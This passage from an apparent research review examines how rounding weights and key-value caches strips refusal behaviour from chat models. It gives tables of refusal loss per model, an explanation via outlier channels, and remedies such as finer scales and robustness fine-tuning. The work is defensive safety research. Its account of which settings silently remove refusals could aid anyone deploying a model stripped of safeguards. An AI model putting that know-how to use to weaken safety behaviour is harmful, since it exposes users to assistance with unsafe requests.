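| SpinQuant | 8.57 | 54.9 |
| OSTQuant | 8.29 | 57.5 |
| Contrastive loss | 8.41 | 60.1 |

The contrastive loss gave the best safety score despite slightly worse perplexity than OSTQuant. Among the four other methods, however, lower perplexity always went with higher safety. GPTQ's loss of safety was also easy to detect from perplexity, which rose more than eightfold. Reconstruction error is evidently a partial indicator of safety.

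In the same framework, ordinary reconstruction objectives scored between 57.2% and 58.0%, so the new loss added 2 to 3 points. Part of this gain may come from choosing the most favourable weight for the second term, 0.75. Weights of 0.5 and 1 gave safety scores of 58.1% and 59.0%.

SafetyBench may also be the wrong test, because it measures whether a model can recognize unsafe conduct, and a model can recognize such conduct and still assist with it. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B without its usual refusals. It gave safe answers to only 63.3% of their difficult prompts, compared with 93.1% for the original, yet both versions scored 73.9% on SafetyBench. However, Wee and colleagues report that their method also resisted harmful requests best on Qwen2-7B.

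Chen and colleagues also changed the objective, but they retrained the quantized model. They gave benign prompts to the original and quantized models, then trained the quantized one to prefer the original's answers. They updated only the weights with the largest product of weight and gradient. On Llama-2-7B-Chat at 4 bits, compliance with harmful requests fell from 42.2% to 13.9% when they updated 20% of the weights, and to 1.8% when they updated 60%. Benign prompts can therefore help restore refusals if the training compares the two models' answers. This counts against the strong form of the hypothesis, that only harmful requests can supply the missing information, although retraining can change a model much more than calibration does.

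### Rounding the key-value cache

A model can also stop refusing some requests after quantization that uses no calibration corpus. While writing an answer, a language model stores two vectors per layer, a key and a value, for every earlier token. Engineers often round this *key-value cache* to save memory, calculating the scales from the stored numbers themselves and leaving the weights unchanged.

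Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested 11 chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They measured the percentage of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance. The table also shows how each model did with the remedy they recommend for it. "Finer scales" means a separate scale for every 64 entries of a vector.

| Model | Bits | Refusals lost, % | Remedy | Lost with remedy, % |
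|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 4 | 0.8 | Finer scales | 0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2 | Finer scales | 7.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3 | First two layers not rounded | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 51.6 | Finer scales | 7.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 91.8 | Finer scales | 2.7 |

Mistral's perplexity was 1.03 times the original, so a routine perplexity check would have missed its loss of refusals. Qwen's collapse would have been obvious, because its perplexity was already about 1,800 times the original at 6 bits. LLaMA lost only 1.7% of its refusals at 3 bits, although its perplexity rose to 31.0. Gemma kept nearly all its refusals at 3 bits but lost almost all of them at 2 bits.

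Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou trace the differences to *outlier channels*, entries of the key and value vectors that vary much more than the rest. Suppose one channel spans a range of 60 and a channel that matters for refusals spans 2. With 4 bits and one scale for the whole layer, the quantizer divides the range of 60 into 15 steps of 4. The refusal channel fits within a single step, so rounding erases most of its variation. If it had its own scale, its steps would be about 0.13 wide. But a separate scale would not make the steps narrower if the refusal channel were the widest one.

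They test this by comparing shared and separate scales at the layer where rounding removes the most refusals. Separate scales prevented all the losses at that layer in Gemma, 77% in Mistral and 55% in Qwen. This comparison helps predict which remedy will work, and finer scales indeed barely helped Qwen at 4 bits, where it still lost 88.2% of its refusals. The comparison doesn't explain why Qwen lost so many, since a shared scale should represent the widest channels well. General damage is the simpler explanation, because Qwen's perplexity also became much worse.

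Perplexity can also miss a loss of refusal behaviour if refusals depend on directions with small activations. If those directions have a thousandth of the average squared activation, noise spread evenly across all directions makes their signal-to-noise ratio a thousand times worse than average. The signal can be weak even on harmful prompts, not just on average because such prompts are rare in the calibration set, so adding more of them would not necessarily fix the problem.

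Heavy rounding can remove much of a model's ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B complied with more than half of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, but it also refused 85.2% of safe requests, up from 2.0%. Standard 8-bit formats can also reduce safety. In vLLM, a program for serving language models, Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit floating-point format and 7.1% with another, compared with 0.2% for evenly spaced 8-bit values in simulation.

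### Spreading safety behaviour through the network

Some safety behaviour depends on a small share of a model's weights, which may make it easier to damage by accident. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) notes that quantization, random noise and hardware faults can weaken safety behaviour, and proposes making safety training more robust with zeroth-order optimization, which adjusts weights without computing gradients.

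In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) fine-tune models so that refusals depend on more of the network. In tests on four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, the success rate of some attacks fell by up to 90%, while general abilities changed little. These attacks were deliberate, but if compressed models also lose refusals because a few important weights are accidentally damaged, the fine-tuned models should keep more of their refusals after ordinary pruning or quantization. Researchers could test this by compressing the original and fine-tuned versions with the same benign calibration text and comparing how often each still refuses.
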